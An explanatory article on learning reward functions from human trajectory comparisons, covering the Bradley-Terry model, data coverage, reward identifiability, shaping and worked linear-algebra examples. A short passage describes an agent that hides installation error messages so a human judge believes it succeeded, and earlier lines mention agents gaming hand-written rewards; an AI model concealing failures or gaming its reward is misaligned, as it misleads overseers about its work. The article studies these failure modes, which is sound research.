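# What trajectory comparisons reveal about a reward function, inside and outside the compared trajectories

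## Learning a reward from comparisons of trajectories

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer agent on a task whose goal is hard to write as a formula. A person watches pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. One algorithm fits a numerical reward function to those choices, and another trains the agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function by hand, and hand-written rewards often go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that gathered intermediate rewards without achieving the actual goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid negative scores. Comparisons remove the need to write the function by hand, because people can recognise a good backflip without being able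 to specify one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

The fitted reward function also assigns a reward to behaviour that nobody compared, and a trained agent may well behave that way.

### States, trajectories and returns

The standard mathematical description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The preference-based version is the same, except that the agent has comparisons of trajectories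 instead of access to r.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from the start of an episode to its end produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A segment σ is a shorter, unbroken stretch of a trajectory. The return of either is the sum of its rewards, discounted where γ is below 1:

R(σ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

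Both the policy and the environment can be random, so a policy corresponds to a probability distribution over trajectories. That distribution determines how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, a quantity usually written d^π(s, a). *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines it separately for each time step, as the probability of being in s and taking a at that step. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) adds these probabilities up over the episode. Under either definition, d^π depends on both the policy and the environment. For example, a driving policy that keeps to the right-hand lane almost never visits states in the left-hand lane, so data recorded from it contain almost no information about those states.

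### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward to human choices requires some assumption about how choices arise from rewards. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ² as

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(σ²) − R(σ¹))).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring σ¹ equal R(σ¹) − R(σ²). If the two segments have equal returns, the person picks each with probability 0.5. If the return of σ¹ is higher by 1, the person picks it with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, with probability 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo ratings used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to both returns leaves every probability unchanged. This is one of several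 changes to a reward that no comparison can detect.

The model is a strong simplification. It rules out circular preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that errors become vanishingly rare as the difference in reward between two segments grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a response is random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95. They also summed rewards within a segment without discounting, which assumes that the viewer doesn't care when in the segment something happens. Zhan and colleagues developed theory under weaker assumptions. They let the preference probability be any increasing function of the difference in returns, with Bradley-Terry as the usual special case, and they allow the reward to depend on the trajectory as a whole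 instead of being a sum over its steps.

### From comparisons to a policy

A policy runs in the environment, and a program cuts segments from the recorded trajectories and pairs them. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the segments were clips of one to two seconds. They generally started from different states, because the method did not assume that the system could be reset to a chosen state. Theoretical work omits these details and treats the pairs as draws from a comparison distribution. Zhan and colleagues write μ₀ and μ₁ for the distributions of the two members of a pair.

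A person then looks at each pair. The contractors in the 2017 experiments could choose one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the database. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The authors used comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores.

Next comes the reward model, the function that will stand in for the unknown true reward. It is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, and the standard way to set them is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters under which the recorded answers are most probable. In symbols, the fit maximises

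Σ ln P̂(preferred segment ≻ rejected segment),

where the sum runs over the dataset and P̂ is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the model's own returns. A toy case shows what the fit does. Suppose four people compare the same two segments and three of them favour the first. The likelihood p³(1 − p) peaks at p = 3/4, so the fitted difference in returns is ln 3, or about 1.1. Had all four favoured the first, the likelihood would go on rising as the difference grew, and there would be no best finite value. For this reason practical fits include some restraint on the size of the reward. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights; Zhu and colleagues, who study rewards that are linear in known features, put a fixed bound on the length of the weight vector.

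Real datasets consist mostly of pairs that occur only once. The network can learn from them only because its parameters are shared across segments, so an answer about one pair shifts the predicted returns of many other segments, including segments outside the dataset.

The policy is then trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with predicted rewards in place of true ones. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward after 700 human answers. Results on seven Atari games with 5,500 answers were more mixed. The agent matched or beat training on the true reward in some games, but in Qbert it failed to get past the first level. Their system ran the stages concurrently, so the policy kept producing new segments for people to judge while it learned. Other systems collect all their comparisons before training, which theorists call the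 offline setting.

The optimisation often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the policy that training started from. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a situation x and possible outputs y it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

In words: take the outputs that the new policy actually produces, and average the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes them than the reference policy did. If the reference chooses between two outputs with equal probability and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite when the new policy produces something that the reference never would. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*,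 subtract the penalty from the reward itself, so that the policy maximises

r̂(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where r̂ is the reward model and β sets the strength of the penalty. They give three reasons for it. It keeps some randomness in the policy, it keeps the text coherent in tasks where people judged only style, and it stops the policy from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid. The last of these amounts to an admission that the range has limits.

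### Language models as the one-step case

In language model training, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, in an environment that presents a prompt. The model responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. This kind of decision problem, with one choice per episode, is called a contextual bandit, and Zhu and colleagues note that a Markov decision process with one step and no transitions reduces to it. A response consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words), which could be treated as separate actions. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Importance of Online Data* that treating them as one action is reasonable because the state is the text so far and the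 only randomness between tokens comes from the model's own choices.

For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with its response, its return is the single number r(x, y), and the comparison distribution consists of a distribution of prompts and a distribution of responses to them. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and fitted the reward model to those pairs with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change that likelihood, so they fixed the zero point by setting the average score of human-written demonstrations to 0. They applied the KL penalty to each token to limit what they called overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

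Some later methods drop the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Song and colleagues describe DPO as using the same Bradley-Terry likelihood, with β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] in place of the reward, so the policy still contains a reward function.

### A short history

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, one led by Riad Akrour. The following year, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) presented *APRIL*, a system motivated by swarm robotics, where an expert can neither write a reward for the individual robot nor demonstrate what it should do. The expert ranked each new behaviour against the best one so far, and the algorithm fitted a linear score to the rankings and used it to pick the next behaviour to show. A couple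 of dozen rankings were enough for two small test problems, a car that must climb out of a valley and a simulated cancer treatment. Christiano and colleagues used the same basic approach with neural networks, but had people compare short clips instead of whole trajectories. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work for less than ten times the human effort. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Researchers working on language models usually call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a name that Kaufmann and colleagues also apply to other kinds of feedback, such as corrections and advice.

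### One distribution for the comparisons, another for the policy

The segments that people compare come from whichever policies produced them. For InstructGPT, most came from models trained on human demonstrations, and a smaller share came from models already optimised against a reward model. Optimisation then changes which trajectories the policy produces and how often, so the reward model has to score a different distribution from the one it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues recognised this problem in 2019 and, in some runs, kept collecting human judgements on the new policy's output during training.

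Two terms make the mismatch precise. The support of the comparison distribution is the set of segments, or of state-action pairs, that it produces with positive probability. Support is a yes-or-no matter: outside it, no comparison will ever appear, however large the dataset grows. Coverage is a matter of degree, and describes how well the data represent the trajectories that a given policy produces. In the one-step case Song and colleagues measure it by the largest value of

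π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

over all prompts and responses, where μ is the distribution that supplied the compared responses. If this ratio never exceeds C, then any error that the reward model makes on individual responses is, on average under π, at most C times as large as on average under μ. A response outside the support that π can still produce makes the ratio infinite, and the bound is then worthless.

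A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one rare response from 0.0001 to 0.01 and scales down the rest evenly. The ratio for that response is 100, but the divergence is under 0.04 because it is an average, and a large change to a rare response has little effect on it.

In tasks with many steps, the ratio between a target policy's probabilities and those in the data can be much larger for whole trajectories than for state-action pairs. For example, if a task has ten steps with two actions at each, the data contain both actions equally often, and the target policy always takes the first, then the target policy is twice as likely as the data to take that action at any one step, but 1,024 times as likely to produce the full sequence of ten. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes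 a bound on the trajectory ratio and cites a proof that offline learning from preferences in general requires one. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives a guarantee from the much smaller state-action ratio, under its own assumptions about how clearly preferences reveal returns.

Coverage is relative to a policy, so a dataset can represent cautious driving very well and fast driving hardly at all. Theorists mostly study coverage of the optimal policy, and *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025), a study of pooling comparisons from users with similar tastes, warns that performance can fall significantly when the data cover that policy poorly. In practice, nobody knows the optimal policy, or the policy that training will produce, when the comparisons are collected. Training selects a policy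 for its high score under the reward model, whether that score comes from segments that people judged or from the model's extrapolation to segments they never saw.

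## What unlimited comparisons of all trajectories would identify

With more comparisons, a reward model has to extrapolate less to segments that nobody has judged. But even if people compared every possible pair any number of times, some uncertainty about the reward function would remain, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions lead to the same choices for several kinds of comparison.

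We can treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function r and returns f(r), the data that r would produce under unlimited sampling. For pairwise comparisons, f(r) is the list of all preference probabilities, one for each pair of trajectories that people may see. If f(r₁) = f(r₂), no learning algorithm can distinguish r₁ from r₂ using this data. The function f therefore sorts reward functions into groups with the same output, and the data can at best identify the group that contains the true reward. The ambiguity of the data source is the set of rewards in that group.

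Ambiguity can be harmless. Suppose the reward is used only to find an optimal policy, and let g(r) be the set of policies that are optimal under r. The data are then sufficient if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g.

These results concern population-level identifiability, which is what someone would know about the reward after learning the exact preference probability of every pair of trajectories in a stated set. This depends heavily on which pairs are in the set. In the version Skalse and colleagues study, the reward r(s, a, s′) may depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state and action. Trajectories are infinite, with a known discount factor γ below 1, and an episode ends by entering a terminal state where all further rewards are 0. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with a known factor β that multiplies the difference in returns. The larger β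 is, the fewer mistakes they make. Many authors call this pattern of mistakes Boltzmann noise.

### Comparisons of every possible segment

By Theorem 3.8, if people compare all the segments that can occur in the environment, of any length and from any state, their answers determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined, and those can't affect anything the agent does in that environment.

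The proof needs just one kind of pair. One segment is a single state s with no action, so its return is 0. The other takes one step, from s to s′ by action a, so its return is r(s, a, s′). If p is the probability that a person prefers the step, then

r(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln [p / (1 − p)].

With β = 1, a person who prefers the step 73% of the time reveals a reward of 1. If β were unknown, the same calculation would give the reward only up to a positive scale factor, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

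In practice, labellers do not choose between a short clip and a clip in which nothing happens. Skalse and colleagues attribute the strength of the result to the very flexible comparisons it allows, and leave limits on segment length to future work.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

Comparisons of complete trajectories from the start of an episode reveal less. They leave room for potential shaping, a way of moving reward between steps that Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

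r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves.

Take an environment with two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, can stay or move at every step, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 for each step spent staying in B and 0 for everything else. Shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 gives very different numbers:

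| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 |

An agent that moves to B immediately and stays there earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, it earns 9 on the first step and nothing afterwards. If it moves to B, goes straight back and then stays in A, it earns 0 under the true reward and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 under the shaped one. Every infinite trajectory from A has the same return under both rewards, so people comparing whole trajectories would give the same answers under either. Comparisons of single steps would differ. With β = 1, someone would prefer a step spent in B to the move from A to B 73% of the time under the true reward, but only about once in 8,000 comparisons under the shaped one.

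*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping changes the return of a T-step trajectory by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because all the potentials in between cancel. As T grows, the first term shrinks to 0, leaving −Φ(s₀). If all starting states have the same potential k, every return falls by k, so the differences between returns stay the same.

In Theorem 3.9, Skalse and colleagues prove that the comparisons leave nothing else undetermined, apart from the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach from the start. If two rewards give returns that differ by the same constant on every full trajectory, the argument takes any reachable state s and one route to it. Every continuation from s can follow that same route, so the returns under the two rewards must differ by the same amount on every continuation. This amount depends only on s and is the potential at s.

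Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate the result more simply in *When Your AIs Deceive You*: the comparisons determine the return of every possible trajectory up to one additive constant. Each preference probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, so anyone who knows all the probabilities can pick a reference trajectory and calculate every other return relative to it.

This is enough for choosing a policy in the same environment. A policy's value is the average return of the trajectories it produces, so adding a constant to every return raises the value of all policies equally without changing their ranking. The argument doesn't apply to an environment with different transitions.

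### Why mistakes carry information

Perfectly consistent answers reveal less about a reward function than noisy ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example in which an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning some positive amount and losing 10. Gambling is the better policy if the win is worth more than 10. Someone who never makes mistakes will always prefer a clip of a win to a clip of playing safe, and playing safe to a loss. Those answers are the same whether the win is worth 11 or 9, even though the best policy differs.

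The answers in this case give only the order of the outcomes (ordinal information), but choosing a policy requires the relative sizes of the gaps between them (cardinal information). Boltzmann noise reveals these sizes because people make more mistakes when the gap is small. With β = 1, a person would prefer playing safe to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. This difference identifies the better policy in theory, but in practice nobody will ask about one pair often enough to measure it. If all the stakes were a tenth as large, the person would favour the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, and a feasible number of answers could distinguish the two.

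The noise must also have the assumed form. If a person gives the wrong answer on 10% of all pairs, however large the gap in return, their answers reveal only how the trajectories rank. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results rely heavily on the precise structure of the noise.

How precisely noiseless comparisons of all possible segments determine a reward function depends on the environment. In Theorem 3.10, Skalse and colleagues show that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes an answer, and that any change that leaves all the answers the same must preserve the order of the rewards of possible transitions and keep zero rewards at zero. They give one environment where only scaling goes undetected and another where every change that meets those two conditions does. In the first, a single state has two actions with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better action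 once ties with taking the worse one twice, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their overall scale unknown. In the second, the agent earns a positive reward on its first step and 0 from then on, and any positive value for that first reward would give the same answers.

Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect at least three kinds of change to a reward function: potential shaping with equal potentials at the starting states, positive scaling, and changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.11). In some environments, other changes also go undetected, but the paper does not determine exactly which ones.

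Choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, also provide cardinal information, even without noise. A choice between playing safe for certain and a coin toss between the win and the loss would settle the gambling example directly. Theorem 3.12 shows that noiseless choices between all lotteries determine the reward up to exactly the same three changes. It builds on von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that such choices fix a utility function up to its scale and zero point. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) connects this to rewards by proving that rescaling and shifting all returns corresponds exactly to rescaling and shaping the reward.

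### Segments of equal length

Researchers usually show people two segments with the same number of steps, which excludes the comparisons that would fix the zero point of the reward. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the undiscounted return of every n-step segment by cn. This increase cancels when both segments have n steps, so no preference probability changes.

Adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy only when episodes can end early. Knox and colleagues consider an agent that receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to get there quickly, since three steps total −3 and ten steps total −10. Adding 2 to every reward turns each −1 into +1, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Comparisons of equal-length segments can't distinguish the two rewards, even with unlimited noisy answers.

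The result is consistent with the claim that a constant doesn't change the best policy, because the two constants are different. Lang and colleagues' constant applies to the return of a whole trajectory, whatever its length. A constant added to each step raises the return of a long episode more than that of a short one. If no episode ends and γ is below 1, adding c to every step is the same as shaping with the potential −c/(1 − γ) in every state, which also leaves the best policy unchanged. This equivalence fails if there is a terminal state, because a terminal state's potential must be 0.

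A pair in which one episode finishes early would reveal the constant, if the model counts the missing steps as zero reward. Another remedy is to make all episodes equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did. Knox and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity may partly explain why researchers so often do this. In Knox and colleagues' own grid-world tasks, where episodes could end early, the standard model performed extremely badly until they added a workaround. Language models trained in one-step episodes avoid the problem.

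Consistent answers about equal-length segments leave even more about the reward function undetermined. Knox and colleagues construct an environment where the agent can exit directly with a large penalty or take a two-step detour with a smaller penalty per step. Suppose the direct exit has a penalty of 10. The detour is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 4, for a total of 8, but worse if each has a penalty of 6. Someone who compares single steps without mistakes would prefer a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, so their answers can't show which route is better.

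Comparisons of single-step segments also can't identify the discount factor γ, which determines, for example, whether a reward of 2 three steps from now is worth more than a reward of 1 now. The later reward is worth about 1.46 if γ = 0.9 but only 0.25 if γ = 0.5. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner already knows γ.

### Regret instead of return

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge segments by the sum of the rewards inside them, which they call the partial return. In one of their examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because it contains no penalty, but most viewers would probably prefer the second.

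They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here V*(s) is the expected return from state s under an optimal policy, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and acting optimally afterward. An optimal action adds nothing to the sum, and any other action adds a positive amount. The log-odds of preferring σ¹ to σ² are then regret(σ²) − regret(σ¹).

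Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all equal-length segments, judged by regret, always identify the set of optimal policies. A segment has zero regret exactly when it contains only optimal actions. These segments rank highest, so the full ranking reveals the optimal actions in each state. The proof requires neither noise nor a known discount factor. In the gambling example, a person who judges by regret prefers gambling to playing safe whenever the win is worth more than 10, even in a segment where the gambler loses.

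The proof is short because it makes a strong assumption. To judge by regret, people must already recognise optimal behaviour, so their answers reveal the policy that the reward was supposed to help find. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible where people lack expertise. Comparisons by regret also reveal less about the reward than comparisons by partial return. In the two-state example above, moving to B and staying in B are both optimal, so both have zero regret under the true reward and under the shaped one. Even single-step comparisons would no longer distinguish the two rewards, although both rewards lead to the same optimal policy.

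The two models differ mainly on segments. If transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, the models give identical probabilities. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the differences also largely disappear in single-step training of language models.

Evidence from human subjects favours regret, at least in simple tasks. Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare segments from a delivery game on a grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination, small penalties for moving and a 50-point penalty for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted their answers better than partial return did, and rewards learned under the regret model tended to produce better policies.

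Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested whether people can learn to judge segments in a chosen way. Displaying each segment's partial return or regret moved people's answers significantly towards the displayed quantity. Training people to calculate the quantity, with ten subjects in each group, also moved their answers significantly towards it. When subjects trained on the delivery game then judged a spaceship game, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret did not. Even so, untrained subjects matched the regret model more closely than the trained subjects matched partial return. Four of the researchers also worked on the 2022 study, so this isn't an independent test, but it does show that the correct model of the judge depends partly on the instructions and on what the screen displays.

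Other proposals add an estimate of the future to partial return. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds a value V(s_T) for the segment's final state, which represents what the person expects to happen next and need not assume optimal behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, and argues that this model requires people to know less about the environment than the regret model does.

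### Comparisons that cover only part of the space

All of these theorems assume that people judge every pair in the stated set infinitely often. Even a task with ten steps and two actions per step has more than half a million pairs of action sequences, and each pair needs enough repeated judgments to measure a probability.

The theorems also assume that the learner has the right model of the person. If the model is wrong, even unlimited comparisons can identify something other than the true reward function. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs software and hides the error messages when an installation fails. A person who sees only a clean log may believe the installation succeeded. If what the person sees depends deterministically on what happened, unlimited comparisons identify, up to a constant, the return that the person believes each trajectory earned. Training on this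 return rewards the agent for hiding errors.

A wrong model of how people compare trajectories can also be harmless. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the learner can fit their answers perfectly by using Q*(s, a) − V*(s) as the reward. In a task that never ends early, maximising that function still leads to an optimal policy.

The assumption that every pair is compared is easier to relax. If only some pairs are compared, unlimited answers determine the difference in returns between the two segments in each of those pairs. Adding these differences along a chain of compared pairs gives the difference between any two segments in the chain. Anything further requires assumptions about the form of the reward.

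Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, define identifiability in this way, relative to a comparison distribution, for returns that are weighted sums of k known trajectory features. For the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the usual condition for identifiability is that the feature differences between compared trajectories span all k dimensions. Suppose the features of a driving task are speed and distance from other cars. If the two trajectories in every pair differ only in speed, the answers reveal how much people value speed but not how much they value distance, however many answers are collected.

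## What a given set of comparisons fixes and leaves free

Comparisons of driving trajectories that differ only in speed are enough to decide between any two trajectories that keep the same distance from other cars. Similarly, every limited set of comparisons fixes some differences in return exactly and leaves others completely open, and a short linear algebra calculation can identify which differences are fixed.

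### One equation per comparison

For a segment σ, let n_σ(s, a) be the number of times the agent takes action a in state s. (With a discount factor, a visit at step t counts γᵗ instead of 1.) The return is then a sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by these visit counts:

R(σ) = Σ n_σ(s, a) r(s, a).

Suppose people prefer σ¹ to σ² with probability p. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) = ln [p / (1 − p)], where x = n_σ¹ − n_σ².

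Each comparison gives one linear equation in the unknown rewards. Visits that the two segments have in common cancel out of the equation.

The comparisons determine the difference in return for an uncompared pair exactly when its difference in visit counts, y, lies in the span of the differences x from the compared pairs. If y is a weighted sum of those differences, the same weighted sum of the log-odds gives the difference in return. If y lies outside the span, some change v to the reward function affects the new pair's difference in return but no compared pair's. Adding a multiple of v to the reward then leaves every observed probability unchanged and can give the new pair any difference in return. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same idea in a proof about two environments. When the second environment allows differences outside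 the span of the first, the proof constructs a "witness reward" that differs from the true reward only in a direction that cannot be detected in the first environment.

### An example with five actions

For example, a task might have one state and five actions, with rewards R1 to R5. People compare two-step segments, without discounting. In the segment (1,2), the agent takes action 1 and then action 2.

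People compare (1,2) with (1,3) and prefer the first with probability 0.731. Action 1 cancels, so R2 − R3 = ln(0.731/0.269) = 1. They then compare (1,3) with (3,4) and prefer the first with probability 0.881. This time action 3 cancels, and R1 − R4 = 2. These two equations have the following consequences:

| Pair | Difference in return | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) and (1,3) | R2 − R3 | 1 (asked) |
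| (1,3) and (3,4) | R1 − R4 | 2 (asked) |
| (1,2) and (3,4) | (R1 − R4) + (R2 − R3) | 3 |
| (1,3) and (2,4) | (R1 − R4) − (R2 − R3) | 1 |
| (2,5) and (3,5) | R2 − R3 | 1 |
| (1,4) and (2,3) | R1 + R4 − R2 − R3 | anything |
| (1,5) and (1,2) | R5 − R2 | anything |

The comparisons imply that people would prefer (1,2) to (3,4) with probability 0.953, even though nobody was asked to compare them. They also determine the fourth row, although (2,4) was never shown.

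The two equations don't determine how often people would choose (1,4) over (2,3), although people saw all four actions. The equations relate the reward of action 1 to that of action 4, and the reward of action 2 to that of action 3, but they don't relate one pair to the other. For example, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for actions 1 to 4 satisfy both equations, and so do 0, 1, 0 and −2. People would choose (1,4) 73% of the time under the first set of rewards and about 5% of the time under the second.

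Action 5 appears in neither equation, so the comparison is arbitrary for any pair in which one segment uses it more often than the other. The pair (2,5) and (3,5) also includes action 5, but its comparison is not arbitrary because R5 cancels.

If we ignore the order of the actions, there are 15 two-step segments, which form 105 pairs. The two queries determine the answers for 14 of these pairs. Two more well-chosen queries would determine the answers for all 105, because the differences between equal-length segments span only four dimensions here. The fifth dimension corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward, which changes no answer.

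The two queries help in choosing a policy because they rule out actions 3 and 4, each of which has a better alternative. The best action could still be 1, 2 or 5.

Asking for scores instead of comparisons would not close the gap. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* describes preferences as weaker feedback than scores, since they identify rewards only through differences in return. Exact scores for the three segments shown would give three equations instead of two. But raising R1 and R4 by 1 and lowering R2 and R3 by 1 changes none of the three scores, so the scores would still not determine how (1,4) compares with (2,3).

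### Fewer unknowns through features

Most tasks have far too many states and actions to treat the reward for each as a separate unknown. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the same span condition applies, with each segment's feature totals in place of its visit counts.

Comparisons can determine the difference between two rewards without determining either reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The features differ by (0, 1), so comparisons reveal only the second weight, which is the difference between the two actions' rewards. The first weight stays unknown, and so does the reward of each action.

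In the best case, comparisons among p + 1 trajectories completely determine a reward that is linear in p features. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) show this in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people give graded answers, which state each preference probability exactly, and the table of the trajectories' total features, with an extra column of ones, must have full rank. One of their test environments is part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. A separate reward for each segment would mean 714 unknowns, but if drivers care only about a weighted sum of fuel use, comfort and travel time, there are three unknowns and four well-chosen routes would be enough.

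The five-action task can never meet this rank condition. The action counts of a two-step segment always add up to 2, so the column of ones is half the sum of the count columns. This dependence corresponds to the undetectable constant described earlier.

The saving in the Shanghai example comes entirely from the assumption about what drivers care about. If drivers also care about safety, four routes will still yield three weights that look exact but are wrong. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues caution that in practice people generally don't know whether the reward is linear in the features or which trajectories to pick, so real datasets need many more than p + 1 comparisons.

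### Sampling error and missing directions

So far the preference probabilities have been exact. In practice they come from counting answers. If n people compare a pair and each prefers the first segment with probability p, the standard error of the estimated difference in return is approximately

1 / √(n p (1 − p)).

In the example, the standard error for the first query is about 0.23 with 100 labels and 0.023 with 10,000. For the second query, it is 0.31 and 0.031. These errors carry over to any difference inferred from the two. With 100 labels on each query, the inferred difference of 3 between (1,2) and (3,4) has a standard error of 0.38. Using all 200 labels to compare that pair directly would give 0.33, so inferring the difference through a short chain loses little precision.

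More answers to the same two queries do not help determine the difference between (1,4) and (2,3). Even after a million answers to each query, every value of that difference fits the data equally well. The additional answers only make the estimates of the known differences more precise.

The data can also measure a direction imprecisely. Suppose that the first two queries have 10,000 labels each, and that ten people also compare (1,3) with (2,3), which measures R1 − R2. The difference between (1,4) and (2,3) equals 2(R1 − R2) + (R2 − R3) − (R1 − R4), so the data now determine it in principle. But if R1 and R2 are equal, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.3, nearly all of it from those ten labels. An error this large matters almost as much as a missing direction, but more labels on the third query would fix it.

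The formula also implies that each label gives little information about a very unequal pair, as in the gambling example. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.197 for a difference in return of 1 but 0.000045 for a difference of 10, so estimating the larger difference to the same precision takes more than 4,000 times as many labels.

### Connected comparisons

The span condition becomes simpler when each segment has its own unknown return, unrelated to the others. Statisticians usually model the skill of chess players or the quality of wines this way. The comparisons then form a graph, with a point for each segment and a line between any two that people have compared. The data determine the difference in return between two segments exactly when a path of lines joins them. As Bong and Rinaldo (2021) observe in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, if the graph splits into separate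 groups, no amount of data will determine the ranking of two items from different groups.

In the five-action example, the lines join segments (1,2), (1,3) and (3,4) and leave the other 12 isolated. Connectedness alone would settle three of the 14 settled pairs. The other 11 follow from the assumption that a return is a sum of rewards for single actions.

Such assumptions matter much more in real datasets, where most pairs occur only once and the graph can split into thousands of separate lines.

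A connected graph is necessary for a finite maximum likelihood estimate but not sufficient, because the estimate also depends on how people answered. A segment that wins all its comparisons has no finite fitted return. Ford's exact condition, from 1957, is that in every split of the segments into two groups, each group contains a segment that has beaten one in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The estimate exists and is unique, up to a constant, exactly when every segment can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

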